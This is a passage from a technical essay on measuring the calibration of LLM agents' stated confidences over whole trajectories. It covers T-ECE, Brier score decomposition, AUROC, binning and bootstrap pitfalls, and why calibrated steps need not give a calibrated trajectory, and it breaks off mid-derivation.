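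The last confidence and the minimum have the same T-ECE, but the agent is overconfident in both groups when judged by its last confidence and underconfident in both when judged by its minimum. T-ECE doesn't show this difference because it uses absolute values. The signed gap, which is the mean confidence minus the overall success rate, does show it. The gap is $0.75 - 0.60 = +0.15$ for the last confidence and $0.45 - 0.60 = -0.15$ for the minimum.

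T-BS barely changes from row to row because only one of the Brier score's two terms, $(c-p)^2$, depends on the stated confidence. The other term, $p(1-p)$, is 0.16 for group A and 0.24 for group B, and averages 0.20 under every aggregator in the table. Only the remaining 0.020 to 0.025 reflects miscalibration.

AUROC is identical in all three rows because every aggregator gives group A higher confidence than group B. Pairing each of the six successes with each of the four failures gives 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the failure has the higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 \approx 0.708$.

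A forecast that assigns the base rate of 0.6 to every trajectory would have a T-ECE of 0, which is better than every row of the table, and a T-BS of 0.24, which is worse than every row.

### Long and short trajectories

The three aggregators (last, average and minimum confidence) do not lower confidence merely because a task is long. If an agent states 0.95 at each of twenty steps, all three give 0.95, while the product is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

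Multiplying twenty confidences of 0.95 gives the correct chance of success only if each confidence covers a single action, all twenty actions must be right, and errors are independent. If errors are correlated, the chance of success can be as high as 0.95. Zhang and colleagues call the minimum confidence a "conservative" alternative to the product, but it is never lower than the product, so it is the less conservative estimate.

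The minimum tends to fall as a trajectory gets longer, because an added step can lower it but never raise it. For example, suppose an agent writes 0.95 with 90% probability at each step and 0.65 otherwise, regardless of how the task is going. Its average stays near 0.92 at any length, but its expected minimum is 0.83 after five steps, 0.69 after twenty and 0.65 after fifty.

This matters because failed trajectories are often longer. According to Zhang and colleagues, failing ReAct agents tend to use up all their steps, while the ALFWorld tasks that both ReAct and their own agent solved took ReAct 16.2 steps on average. If every success took 16 steps and every failure 50, the agent with random doubts would have an AUROC of about 0.59 under the minimum, even though its doubts contain no information. Lin and colleagues warn more generally that a measure of uncertainty can appear to predict failure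 only because it tracks length.

The minimum can also improve T-ECE simply because it lowers the confidences. Language models usually overstate their chances of success, so any rule that lowers the numbers tends to bring them closer to the success rate. A fixed discount on every confidence might reduce T-ECE just as much. A lower T-ECE with the minimum than with the last confidence is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the agent's weakest step decided the outcome.

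### Why a perfect agent does not score zero

In a finite sample, the success rate in a bin differs from the true probability by chance. T-ECE counts every such difference as error, whether the rate is too high or too low. *V-ECE* (2026), which proposes another estimator of calibration error, points out that ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Take a bin with $n_m$ trajectories, each with true success probability $p_m$. The observed success rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)/n_m}$, and the average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. A perfectly calibrated agent would thus have an expected score of

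$$\mathbb{E}[\text{T-ECE}] \approx 0.80 \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues use 140 trajectories for each of the two benchmarks, or 14 per bin if they are spread evenly over ten bins. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an expected gap of about 0.11 in bins near the middle of the scale and about 0.05 in those at the ends, for a weighted sum of about 0.08. Its score would mostly fall between 0.04 and 0.13 from one set of 140 trajectories to the next, so a measured T-ECE of 0.10 would not prove miscalibration.

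The floor depends on how the confidences are distributed. If all 140 trajectories were in the top two bins, it would be about 0.03, because each bin would hold more trajectories and success rates near 1 vary less. Spreading the trajectories evenly over twenty bins instead of ten would raise it to about 0.12. Four times as many trajectories would halve the floor.

Subtracting this floor from the measured score does not reliably correct it, because the inflation depends on the true gap in each bin. When the true gap is large, chance widens the observed gap in some samples and narrows it in others, so the deviations roughly cancel, but when the true gap is zero, every deviation adds to the score. The inflation is therefore largest for the best-calibrated agents. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) gives an example with 200 samples in which a measured error of 12% could correspond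 to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences are distributed.

Simulating the floor for the data at hand is safer. The simulation keeps the aggregated confidences $C_i$ as they are, draws an artificial outcome for each trajectory with success probability $C_i$, and computes T-ECE with the same bins. Repeating this several thousand times shows how often a perfectly calibrated agent would score at least as badly as the real one. Lin and colleagues use this type of simulation, which they call a calibrated null, for a related statistic. In the worked example, an agent whose last confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 were exactly right would have an expected T-ECE of 0.14 from chance alone, which is almost the same as the measured 0.15.

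Another approach is to change the estimator. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, estimate the squared calibration error from pairs of predictions. For trajectories, with $U_i = Y_i - C_i$, their formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m:\,n_m \geq 2}\frac{1}{n_m - 1}\sum_{\substack{a,b \in \mathcal{B}_m \\ a \neq b}} U_a U_b.$$

Squaring the average gap in a bin includes each trajectory's error multiplied by itself, which is always positive and inflates the estimate. The formula leaves out those terms and keeps only products of errors from two different trajectories, whose chance parts cancel on average. In the worked example with the last confidence, the ordinary squared error is 0.025 and the corrected one is −0.025. The true squared error can't be negative, but a negative estimate here means that the ten trajectories show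 no sign of miscalibration beyond chance.

*V-ECE* avoids the inflation by using separate data for two steps that ECE performs on the same data. It estimates success rates on one part of the data, then uses the rest to measure how much better those rates predict the outcomes than the original confidences do. Noise in the estimated rates can then only lower the result. However, each step has a smaller sample, which is a serious drawback with 140 trajectories.

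T-BS has no comparable inflation because it is a plain average over trajectories, but it still varies between samples. For a calibrated agent with 140 trajectories whose confidences span the whole scale, its standard error is about 0.017, so two agents tested on different tasks could easily differ by 0.02 by chance.

### Choosing the bins

Wide bins can hide calibration errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. Suppose ten trajectories have a confidence of 0.80 and six succeed, while ten others have a confidence of 0.85 and all succeed. In a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.825 and the success rate is 0.80, a gap of 0.025. In separate bins, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.15, and T-ECE is 0.175. Splitting a bin can never lower T-ECE. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) warns that too few bins can underestimate calibration error, while more bins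 leave fewer samples in each and make the success rates noisier. In a nine-sample example from the tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), going from five bins to ten leaves half the bins empty and two others with a single sample each.

The example with 0.80 and 0.85 also shows a problem specific to written confidences. With ten equal-width bins, 0.80 lies on an edge. If each bin includes its lower edge, 0.80 and 0.85 share a bin and T-ECE is 0.025. If each bin includes its upper edge, they fall in different bins and T-ECE is 0.175. Two programs that use "ten equal-width bins" can therefore produce very different scores from the same file.

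Such ties are common because models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a confidence from 0 to 100 on single questions. In every model, the three most frequent values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. This leaves most bins nearly empty. The last confidence and the minimum of a trajectory cluster in the same way because each is a number the agent wrote. The average takes many values in between, so some of the difference in T-ECE between aggregators may come from how their values fall into the bins.

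*Understanding Model Calibration* notes that bins with equal numbers of trajectories usually have a lower bias than bins of equal width, but they work badly when many values are tied. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 in 42.1% of its responses. With ten equal-count bins, that value fills about four of them, and which responses go in which bin depends on the order of the rows in the file. When a trajectory's confidence is taken as its last or minimum value, one can instead give each distinct value its own bin and merge rare values with a neighbour. This removes the problem of bin edges, but sampling error remains.

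Theory offers some guidance on the number of bins but no universal answer. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and the number of bins that minimises those bounds. For their own estimator, Sun and colleagues suggest a number of bins proportional to the sample size to the power 2/5 in the smoothest case they allow. For 140 trajectories this is about seven, up to an unspecified constant factor. The rule assumes that confidences cover the whole scale, which written confidences rarely do. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without assumptions about how success rates vary with confidence, no method can guarantee a consistent estimate of the squared calibration error from finite data.

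A comparison of two agents' T-ECE should use several reasonable binnings. If one agent has the lower score with five, ten and fifteen bins, under either edge rule, the ranking at least does not depend on an arbitrary choice of binning. If the ranking changes, T-ECE is not enough to determine which agent is better calibrated.

### Confidence intervals

The usual way to compute a confidence interval for T-ECE is the bootstrap, which randomly draws $N$ trajectories with replacement from the $N$ available and recomputes the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval.

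To compute an interval by resampling, one must draw whole trajectories, because the steps of a trajectory share an outcome. If each trajectory had twenty steps with the same confidence, treating the steps as separate observations would narrow the interval by a factor of about 4.5 without adding information. In the experiments on recorded trajectories, Hathidara resampled steps and acknowledges that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty. For the live agent, which attempted each task several times, Hathidara resampled whole tasks instead. Whole tasks are the right unit whenever a benchmark repeats its tasks, because attempts at the same task succeed or fail together more often than attempts at different tasks.

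Any correction fitted to the confidences should also be refitted in each bootstrap round. Lin and colleagues fitted a curve that maps stated confidence to observed success, and measured an error of 0.028 over the steps of 300 trajectories. The bootstrap interval was 0.018 to 0.076 when they resampled trajectories but kept the curve fixed, and 0.017 to 0.133, about twice as wide, when they refitted the curve in each round.

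The measured value lies near the lower end of both intervals. This is typical when bootstrapping calibration error, because each round adds sampling noise to data that already contain some, and noise mostly raises the score. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. Their method gives an interval that includes zero when the data are compatible with perfect calibration. The bootstrap is less of a problem for T-BS because that score is an ordinary average.

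To compare two agents on the same tasks, one should compute the difference in their scores within each round rather than check whether their separate intervals overlap. A hard task tends to worsen both agents' scores, and taking the difference removes much of that shared variation. With only 140 tasks, this can determine whether a modest improvement is detectable.

### What to publish with a T-ECE

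Zhang and colleagues report T-ECE and T-BS under all three aggregators, along with AUROC and success rates. Reporting all three is better than choosing the aggregator with the lowest error afterwards, which would make any method look better calibrated than it is. But their T-ECE formula depends on the number of bins $M$, and neither their description of the metrics nor their list of settings gives $M$, the type of bin or a confidence interval. Nobody can therefore reproduce their T-ECE values exactly from the formula alone, whereas T-BS doesn't require choosing bins.

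Lin and colleagues recommend stating the binning rule, testing other rules, resampling complete trajectories, and reporting signed gaps and a proper score alongside the calibration error. The number of trajectories in each bin is just as useful, because it shows whether a score is based on ten populated bins or two. Readers also need the overall success rate. If an agent states about 0.8 throughout and its success rate rises from 60% to 70%, its calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 even though it is no better at judging its own reliability.

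Before binning, evaluators must decide, among other things, how to treat a step where the software could not read a confidence. Hathidara's software fills in 0.5. In a twenty-step trajectory where every other confidence is 0.9, one such value lowers the average only to 0.88 but lowers the minimum to 0.5, so the minimum may mostly reflect formatting errors. Evaluators must also decide how to label a trajectory that reached the step limit. Counting it as a failure is reasonable if the limit is part of the task, but a different limit would change both the outcomes and the T-ECE.

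For agents that reconsider their actions, the report should also specify whether the calculation uses confidence from before or after reflection. In the successful run of the bowl task, the agent's first proposals have a minimum confidence of 0.70 and an average of 0.84. After reflection, the minimum is 0.80 and the average is 0.88. Zhang and colleagues' definition of T-ECE does not specify which values to use. The later values also depend partly on the threshold for reflection. Lin and colleagues advise switching such controls off during evaluation, or correcting for their effect on which steps the evaluator sees.

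The simplest way to resolve most of these ambiguities is to release the step confidences and the outcome of every trajectory, so that anyone could recompute the scores with other bins, another aggregator or another rule for missing values. For 140 trajectories of at most fifty steps, the release would contain no more than 7,000 confidences and 140 outcomes.

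## Why a calibrated confidence may not separate success from failure

T-ECE and T-BS can rank forecasts in opposite orders, even when computed from the same trajectories. In the ten shopping attempts, the base-rate forecast of 0.6 scores better than the agent's average confidences on T-ECE (0 against 0.10) but worse on T-BS (0.240 against 0.220) and AUROC (0.5 against 0.708). The T-ECE and T-BS rankings differ because T-BS depends on both calibration and resolution, while T-ECE depends only on calibration.

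Papers also differ in what they mean by "calibration". *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) tests 20 language models on six benchmarks and uses the word for how well confidence ranks outcomes. A model could be well calibrated in that sense and still have a very high expected calibration error (ECE).

### Splitting the Brier score

Murphy introduced the standard way to separate the two properties in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), written for weather forecasters. Applying it to trajectories means grouping them by aggregated confidence, so that every trajectory in group $k$ has confidence $C_k$. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ trajectories and has success rate $\bar{y}_k$, and the success rate of all $N$ trajectories is $\bar{y}$.

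The mean squared distance between a set of outcomes and a fixed number is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance from their mean. Outcomes of 0 and 1 with mean $\bar{y}_k$ have variance $\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k)$, so within group $k$

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}(C_k - Y_i)^2 = (C_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 + \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k).$$

The variance of all outcomes, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between them. The average of the last term is therefore

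$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k) = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2.$$

Averaging the first equation over the groups and substituting the second gives

$$\text{T-BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(C_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

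The first term uses the same gaps as T-ECE but squares them. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds. It peaks at 0.25 for a success rate of 50% and falls to zero for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

In the shopping example, group A has an average confidence of 0.80 and a success rate of 0.80, while group B has 0.60 and 0.40. Each group contains half of the trajectories. The calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.20^2 = 0.020$, all of it from group B. Both success rates are 0.20 away from the overall rate of 0.60, so resolution is 0.040. Outcome uncertainty is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.240$, and

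$$0.020 - 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.220.$$

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives the same terms by comparing three forecasts. The original confidences score 0.220. Replacing each confidence with its group's success rate, 0.80 for group A and 0.40 for group B, improves the score to 0.200. The base-rate forecast scores 0.240. Calibration error is the improvement from this replacement, 0.220 − 0.200 = 0.020. Resolution is how much better the group success rates score than the base rate, 0.240 − 0.200 = 0.040.

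A base-rate forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, so its T-BS equals the outcome uncertainty. An agent's confidences score better only if their resolution exceeds their calibration error. The base rate is therefore a useful reference, although the evaluator can know it only after counting the outcomes. Siegert recommends comparing against whatever forecast one would otherwise use, and warns that the overall rate is often a poor choice. For a shopping agent, past success rates for each type of product might be a better reference. If those rates already distinguish group A from group B, the agent's confidences may add nothing.

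### What binning does to the split

The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all trajectories in a bin have the same confidence. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) shows that bins with varied confidences require two more terms. One adds the variance of the confidences within each bin, and the other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes.

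Suppose we put all ten shopping attempts into one bin. Their mean confidence is 0.70 and their success rate is 0.60, so the calibration error is 0.010 and the resolution is zero. The three usual terms then give a Brier score of 0.250 instead of the correct 0.220. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.010 and subtracting the covariance term of 0.040 removes the discrepancy. In a test on forecasts of sea surface temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three usual terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% with few bins.

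Very small groups cause the opposite problem, making resolution look higher than it is. If every trajectory has a different average confidence, each group contains one trajectory and has a success rate of 0 or 1. Measured resolution then equals the whole outcome uncertainty, even if the confidences are random. When confidences carry no information, dividing them into $K$ groups still gives an expected resolution of about $\frac{K-1}{N}\,\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. With 140 trajectories, ten groups and a success rate of 60%, that is 0.015. In the shopping example it is 0.024, so a measured resolution of 0.040 from ten attempts would be weak evidence that the agent could distinguish attempts more likely to succeed from those less likely to.

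### Theorem A

Raghu and colleagues formalise the weakness of T-ECE in their Theorem A. Their proof uses a one-step task with two equally likely histories, $a$ and $b$. The agent succeeds 20% of the time after $a$ and 80% of the time after $b$. A forecast that gives the true success probability, 0.2 after $a$ and 0.8 after $b$, therefore has a T-ECE of 0.

A constant forecast of 0.5 ignores the history. Half of all trajectories succeed, so its T-ECE is also 0. The resolution of the true forecast is

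$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2-0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-0.5)^2 = 0.09,$$

while that of the constant is 0. Outcome uncertainty is 0.25 for both, so the expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.25. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, describe T-ECE as "resolution-blind" for this reason.

The theorem also has a more general part. Take the true success probabilities $q$, sort them into the bins that T-ECE uses, and replace each one with the average of its bin:

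$$G = \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid \text{bin}(q)\,].$$

The average confidence in each bin still matches the success rate, so T-ECE remains 0. But trajectories in the same bin now have the same confidence, so it no longer reflects any real difference between them. The loss of resolution equals the average variance of $q$ within the bins.

With narrow bins, this loss is small, since values in a bin of width 0.1 have a variance of at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The much larger loss of 0.09 in the example comes from the constant forecast itself, which merges 0.2 and 0.8 even though any ordinary binning would separate them. Finer bins cannot fix this problem, because a forecast remains calibrated whenever it gives a set of histories their average success probability, however different those histories are.

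Merging forecasts discards information. Someone who has the forecasts 0.2 and 0.8 can replace both with 0.5, but someone who has only the merged forecast cannot tell which cases were originally 0.2 and which were 0.8. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that forecasts which are better informed in this sense have higher resolution. The result applies to every proper score, including the logarithmic score, because each splits into the same three kinds of terms.

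In a finite sample, the constant can even have a lower T-ECE than the true forecast. Chance differences between confidence and success rate add up across bins, and the constant uses only one bin, so a more informative forecast can look worse calibrated simply because it uses more bins. With 140 trajectories, the earlier approximation for a perfectly calibrated agent gives an expected T-ECE of about 0.034 for the constant 0.5, 0.038 for the true forecast with its two values, and 0.08 for confidences spread evenly over ten bins.

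Theorem A shows that T-ECE can fail to detect a lack of resolution, but it does not imply that agents with a low T-ECE usually lack resolution. Raghu and colleagues still recommend reporting T-ECE as a diagnostic alongside a proper score.

### Perfect ranking with poor calibration

Confidence can also separate success from failure while being poorly calibrated, as with the model that gave 0.95 for right answers and 0.85 for wrong ones. Decomposing the Brier score shows how much calibration error alone can worsen such a forecast's score. Suppose an agent attempts ten difficult tasks and succeeds at three, giving 0.98 to each success and 0.92 to each failure. Every success ranks above every failure, so AUROC is 1.

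The agent's confidences are very poor as probabilities. Their mean is 0.938 and the agent's success rate is 0.30, which gives a T-ECE of about 0.64 with bins of width 0.1. If we group the trajectories by exact confidence, resolution is 0.21, the highest value possible with three successes in ten, but calibration error is 0.593. T-BS is therefore $0.593 - 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.593$, compared with 0.21 for the base-rate forecast.

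The bins can also hide the good ranking. Both 0.92 and 0.98 fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, so resolution calculated from ten equal-width bins is 0. For an agent that writes only high confidences, the evaluator should calculate resolution from the exact values, provided that enough trajectories share each value.

### Round numbers and recalibration

Agents' stated confidences often cluster around a few values. On Tau2-Bench, a benchmark for conversational agents that use tools, Raghu and colleagues found that most of a model's stated confidences lay near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Even two values can give perfect resolution if successes receive one and failures the other. But resolution suffers when most trajectories receive the same value, because that value can't distinguish the successes among them from the failures.

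Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends to shift a cluster of stated confidences rather than spread it out, which can lower ECE without raising AUROC. They also derive a limit on how much the model can learn about values it rarely writes. In their simplified model, the training signal for each possible confidence is at most proportional to the probability that the model writes it. If one value has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the total size of the signals for all values is at most $2\varepsilon$. For a model that writes 0.95 in 98% of cases, the limit is 0.04, even if 0.95 is far from the true probability.

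An evaluator can also adjust the confidences after the agent has written them. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a smooth curve to past trajectories:

$$C' = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\left(\alpha \log\frac{C}{1-C} + \beta\right)\right)}.$$

The evaluator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the adjusted values match the outcomes as well as possible. If $\alpha$ is positive, a higher original confidence always becomes a higher adjusted confidence, so AUROC does not change. When Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the confidences on Tau2-Bench, a proper score improved greatly but AUROC stayed almost the same.

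Zhu and Ebert make the same point about weather forecasts. In principle, a statistical correction can always improve reliability (their term for calibration), but it cannot improve resolution. In the shopping example, changing group B's confidence from 0.60 to 0.40 removes all of the calibration error, but resolution stays at 0.040 because the two groups are the same as before. A correction that maps two different confidences to the same value lowers resolution or leaves it unchanged.

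Adding resolution requires new information, such as a further observation, a test of the agent's work, or a better reading of the history. A correction also requires past trajectories with known outcomes and may stop working when the tasks or the agent change.

Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors if its confidence has low resolution. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model has to discard more than half of its correct ones. The example concerns single answers, but the same trade-off applies to an agent that hands over tasks when its confidence is low.

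### Easy tasks and good attempts

Even a high AUROC can be misleading when an evaluation pools different tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one, and nine easy attempts and one hard attempt succeed. If the agent gives a confidence of 0.9 to every easy attempt and 0.1 to every hard one, the pooled AUROC is 0.9, even though its confidence doesn't separate successes from failures within either task.

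The agent's T-ECE is 0, its resolution is 0.16 and its T-BS is 0.09, below the 0.25 of a base-rate forecast. Of the 100 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher confidence in 81, the two tie in 18, and the failure has the higher confidence in one. AUROC is therefore $(81+9)/100 = 0.90$. The confidence distinguishes the hard task from the other, but all ten attempts at each task have the same confidence, so AUROC within a task is 0.5 and the confidence does not show which attempts failed.

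*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes this distinction for single questions. The paper studies a method that samples several answers to the same question and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The weighting helps only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. A measure of that tendency correctly predicted which source of confidence would work best in the vote. The usual measures, which compare answers across different questions, predicted this less reliably.

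For agents, the comparison that matters depends on the decision. A confidence score that only recognises hard tasks can help a company decide which customer requests need a human, but it can't help choose the best of three attempts at one request. Zhang and colleagues' reflection method compares proposals at the same step of the same task, so a pooled AUROC is little evidence of whether the confidences help in that vote. Evaluators need several attempts at each task to measure how well confidence separates successful attempts from failed ones at the same task.

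Training can introduce the same weakness. To teach a model calibrated confidence, one could use its success rate on each question as the target for every answer to it. The targets would be correct on average, but right and wrong answers to the same question would have identical targets. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the success rate $q_x$ on question $x$ with the correctness $z_i$ of the individual answer:

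$$c_i^* = \lambda q_x + (1-\lambda)z_i.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a success rate of 60%, the target confidence is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average target is still $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. Under a strictly proper score, a model that has only the question to go on therefore still does best by writing 0.6, but a model that can detect errors can learn from the lower targets on wrong answers.

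### Comparing agents with different success rates

Outcome uncertainty also matters when a method changes the agent's actions as well as its confidences. The agent may then succeed more often, and its T-BS can fall even if its forecasts are no better. The table shows how much this matters in Zhang and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, using their results for the last confidence. The outcome uncertainty follows from the success rates, assuming they come from the same runs as those results.

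| Agent | Success rate | Outcome uncertainty | T-ECE | T-BS | T-BS minus outcome uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 0.232 | 0.306 | 0.258 | +0.026 |
| Memory only | 65.7% | 0.225 | 0.109 | 0.220 | −0.005 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.198 | 0.205 | 0.202 | +0.004 |
| Memory and reflection | 74.3% | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.218 | +0.027 |

The last column equals calibration error minus resolution, so a positive value means the confidences scored worse than always predicting the agent's own base rate would have. The complete method, with memory and reflection, has a T-BS 0.040 lower than ReAct's. Its outcome uncertainty is lower by almost exactly the same amount, so its higher success rate accounts for the whole improvement.

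The memory-only agent has a much better T-ECE than the reflection-only agent, but a worse T-BS. Zhang and colleagues take the reflection-only agent's lower T-BS as a sign that reflection makes confidence more decisive. Once outcome uncertainty is subtracted, the memory-only agent is slightly ahead on this measure too. That difference of 0.009 could easily be due to chance with 140 trajectories, so these scores do not establish which agent forecasts better.

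The results differ somewhat for other aggregators. When the minimum confidence is used, the complete method improves T-BS by 0.060 over ReAct, and about 0.019 of that improvement remains after allowing for outcome uncertainty.

The complete method is also a real example of good ranking with a poor scale. Its last confidences have an AUROC of 0.968, yet their T-BS is worse than that of a base-rate forecast. This may be because failures received high confidences, only slightly below those of successes.

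Subtracting outcome uncertainty does not make two agents fully comparable, because outcome uncertainty also limits the resolution each can reach. An agent that succeeds at 95% of its tasks has an outcome uncertainty of only 0.048, and its resolution cannot exceed that. If two methods differ only in how they produce the confidence, the evaluator can apply both to the same recorded trajectories, which makes outcome uncertainty identical. Methods like reflection cannot be compared this way, because their purpose is to change the trajectory.

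### Which decisions need calibration

Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself to weigh costs and benefits. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a failed one costs 9, while handing the task to a person is worth 0. Letting the agent proceed is worthwhile only if

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 9 > 0,$$

or if its chance of success $p$ is above 0.9. If tasks with a stated confidence of 0.95 actually succeed 60% of the time, the average result is a loss of 3 per task. AUROC gives no warning of this, but T-ECE does. Calibration is also necessary for comparing agents, since 0.8 from one agent must mean the same as 0.8 from another before a system can send each task to the better one.

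Calibration without resolution is enough for some purposes. A manager who wants to estimate how many of the next thousand tasks will succeed can multiply a reliable base rate by a thousand.

Confidence only has to rank tasks correctly when the number of checks is fixed in advance. If a reviewer has time for 20 of 100 completed tasks, they should check the 20 with the lowest confidence, whether those values lie around 0.2 or 0.9. Ranking is also enough for choosing one of several attempts at a task, provided that it holds within that task. A team that can set a threshold from past outcomes can also use a badly scaled confidence, such as that of the agent that wrote 0.98 and 0.92.

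Deciding case by case whether an agent should proceed normally requires both calibration and resolution. If an agent reports the base rate of 0.6 for every task, it is calibrated, but every task falls below the 0.9 threshold and goes to a person, including any that were almost certain to succeed. A forecast with resolution could identify those tasks, but the threshold would select the right ones only if the forecast was also calibrated near 0.9. T-ECE averages over the whole scale, so an agent can have a low score and still be overconfident near the threshold.

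Even an accurate chance of success does not always settle what to do. Lin and colleagues point out that two trajectories with the same risk of failure can differ in how easily the agent can recover. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while an email to the wrong recipient may not be. They therefore define the advantage of an intervention $i$, such as stopping the agent to ask a person, as

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t],$$

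where $U$ is the value of the final result, including the cost of intervening. Stopping an agent that has a 30% chance of failure may be worthwhile before it sends the email and a waste of time before it opens the file.

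## Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated trajectory

Deciding whether an agent should continue requires the chance that the whole task will succeed, but many agents only rate their confidence in each step. Even accurate step ratings may not determine that chance. Suppose an agent takes two steps, gives each a confidence of 0.8, and gets each right 80% of the time. In 100 attempts, it makes 20 mistakes at the first step and 20 at the second. If the mistakes always fall in different attempts, 60 attempts are free of mistakes. If they always fall in the same attempts, 80 are. If they are independent, they coincide in four attempts on average, which leaves 64 free of mistakes.

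Suppose an agent reports 0.80 confidence in each of two steps, and each step is right 80% of the time. The confidences are perfectly calibrated, but the chance that both steps are right depends on how the mistakes are related. It is 0.60 if the mistakes never occur together, 0.64 if they are independent, and 0.80 if they always occur together. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.64, which is correct only when the mistakes are independent. Taking the minimum gives 0.80, the highest value that these success rates allow.

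### When errors coincide

Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the corresponding step is right and 0 if it is wrong, $p_1$ and $p_2$ their success rates, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. Lin and colleagues give the chance that both steps are right as

$$\Pr(Y_1 = 1, Y_2 = 1) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.8, the probability that both succeed is $0.64 + 0.16\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their successes. Since $\rho$ can range from −0.25 to 1, this probability ranges from 0.60 to 0.80. Mistakes coincide when they have a common cause, such as a misread instruction. They tend to occur separately when success at one step makes another step harder. For example, an agent that searches thoroughly may find the right jacket but run out of steps before buying it.

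To prove that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated trajectory, Lin and colleagues use two steps that depend on the same coin toss. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of the confidences is 0.25, but the agent completes both steps in half of its attempts. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences and their product are unchanged, but the agent never completes both steps.

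The result depends partly on what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues consider a stricter label, under which a step succeeds only if the task can still succeed afterwards. When the two steps need opposite sides of the coin, the first step always counts as a failure, so its calibrated confidence is 0 and so is the product of the two confidences. They conclude that this label removes the problem, but that nobody can observe it while the agent is working.

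That conclusion is too strong, because the stricter label changes nothing when both steps succeed on heads of the same coin toss. Each step still succeeds half the time, and multiplying the two confidences of 0.5 still gives 0.25. The correct calculation multiplies the first step's 0.5 by the second step's chance of success given that the first succeeded. That chance is 1, so the trajectory succeeds with probability 0.5.

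### A bound on the error

The same calculation works for any number of steps. If $R$ is the chance that all $T$ steps are right, then

$$R = \prod_{k=1}^{T} s_k, \qquad s_k = \Pr(Y_k = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{k-1} = 1).$$

This holds whatever the correlations. The simple product goes wrong because it uses $p_k$, the success rate of step $k$ over all attempts, in place of $s_k$, its success rate in attempts that contain no mistake so far. Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues adds up the effect of swapping one for the other, step by step:

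$$R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k = \sum_{k=2}^{T}\Bigl(\prod_{j<k} s_j\Bigr)(s_k - p_k)\Bigl(\prod_{j>k} p_j\Bigr).$$

The products in brackets are at most 1, so the total error is at most $\sum_k |s_k - p_k|$. Let $R_{k-1}$ be the chance that the first $k-1$ steps are all right, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between that event and success at step $k$. Then

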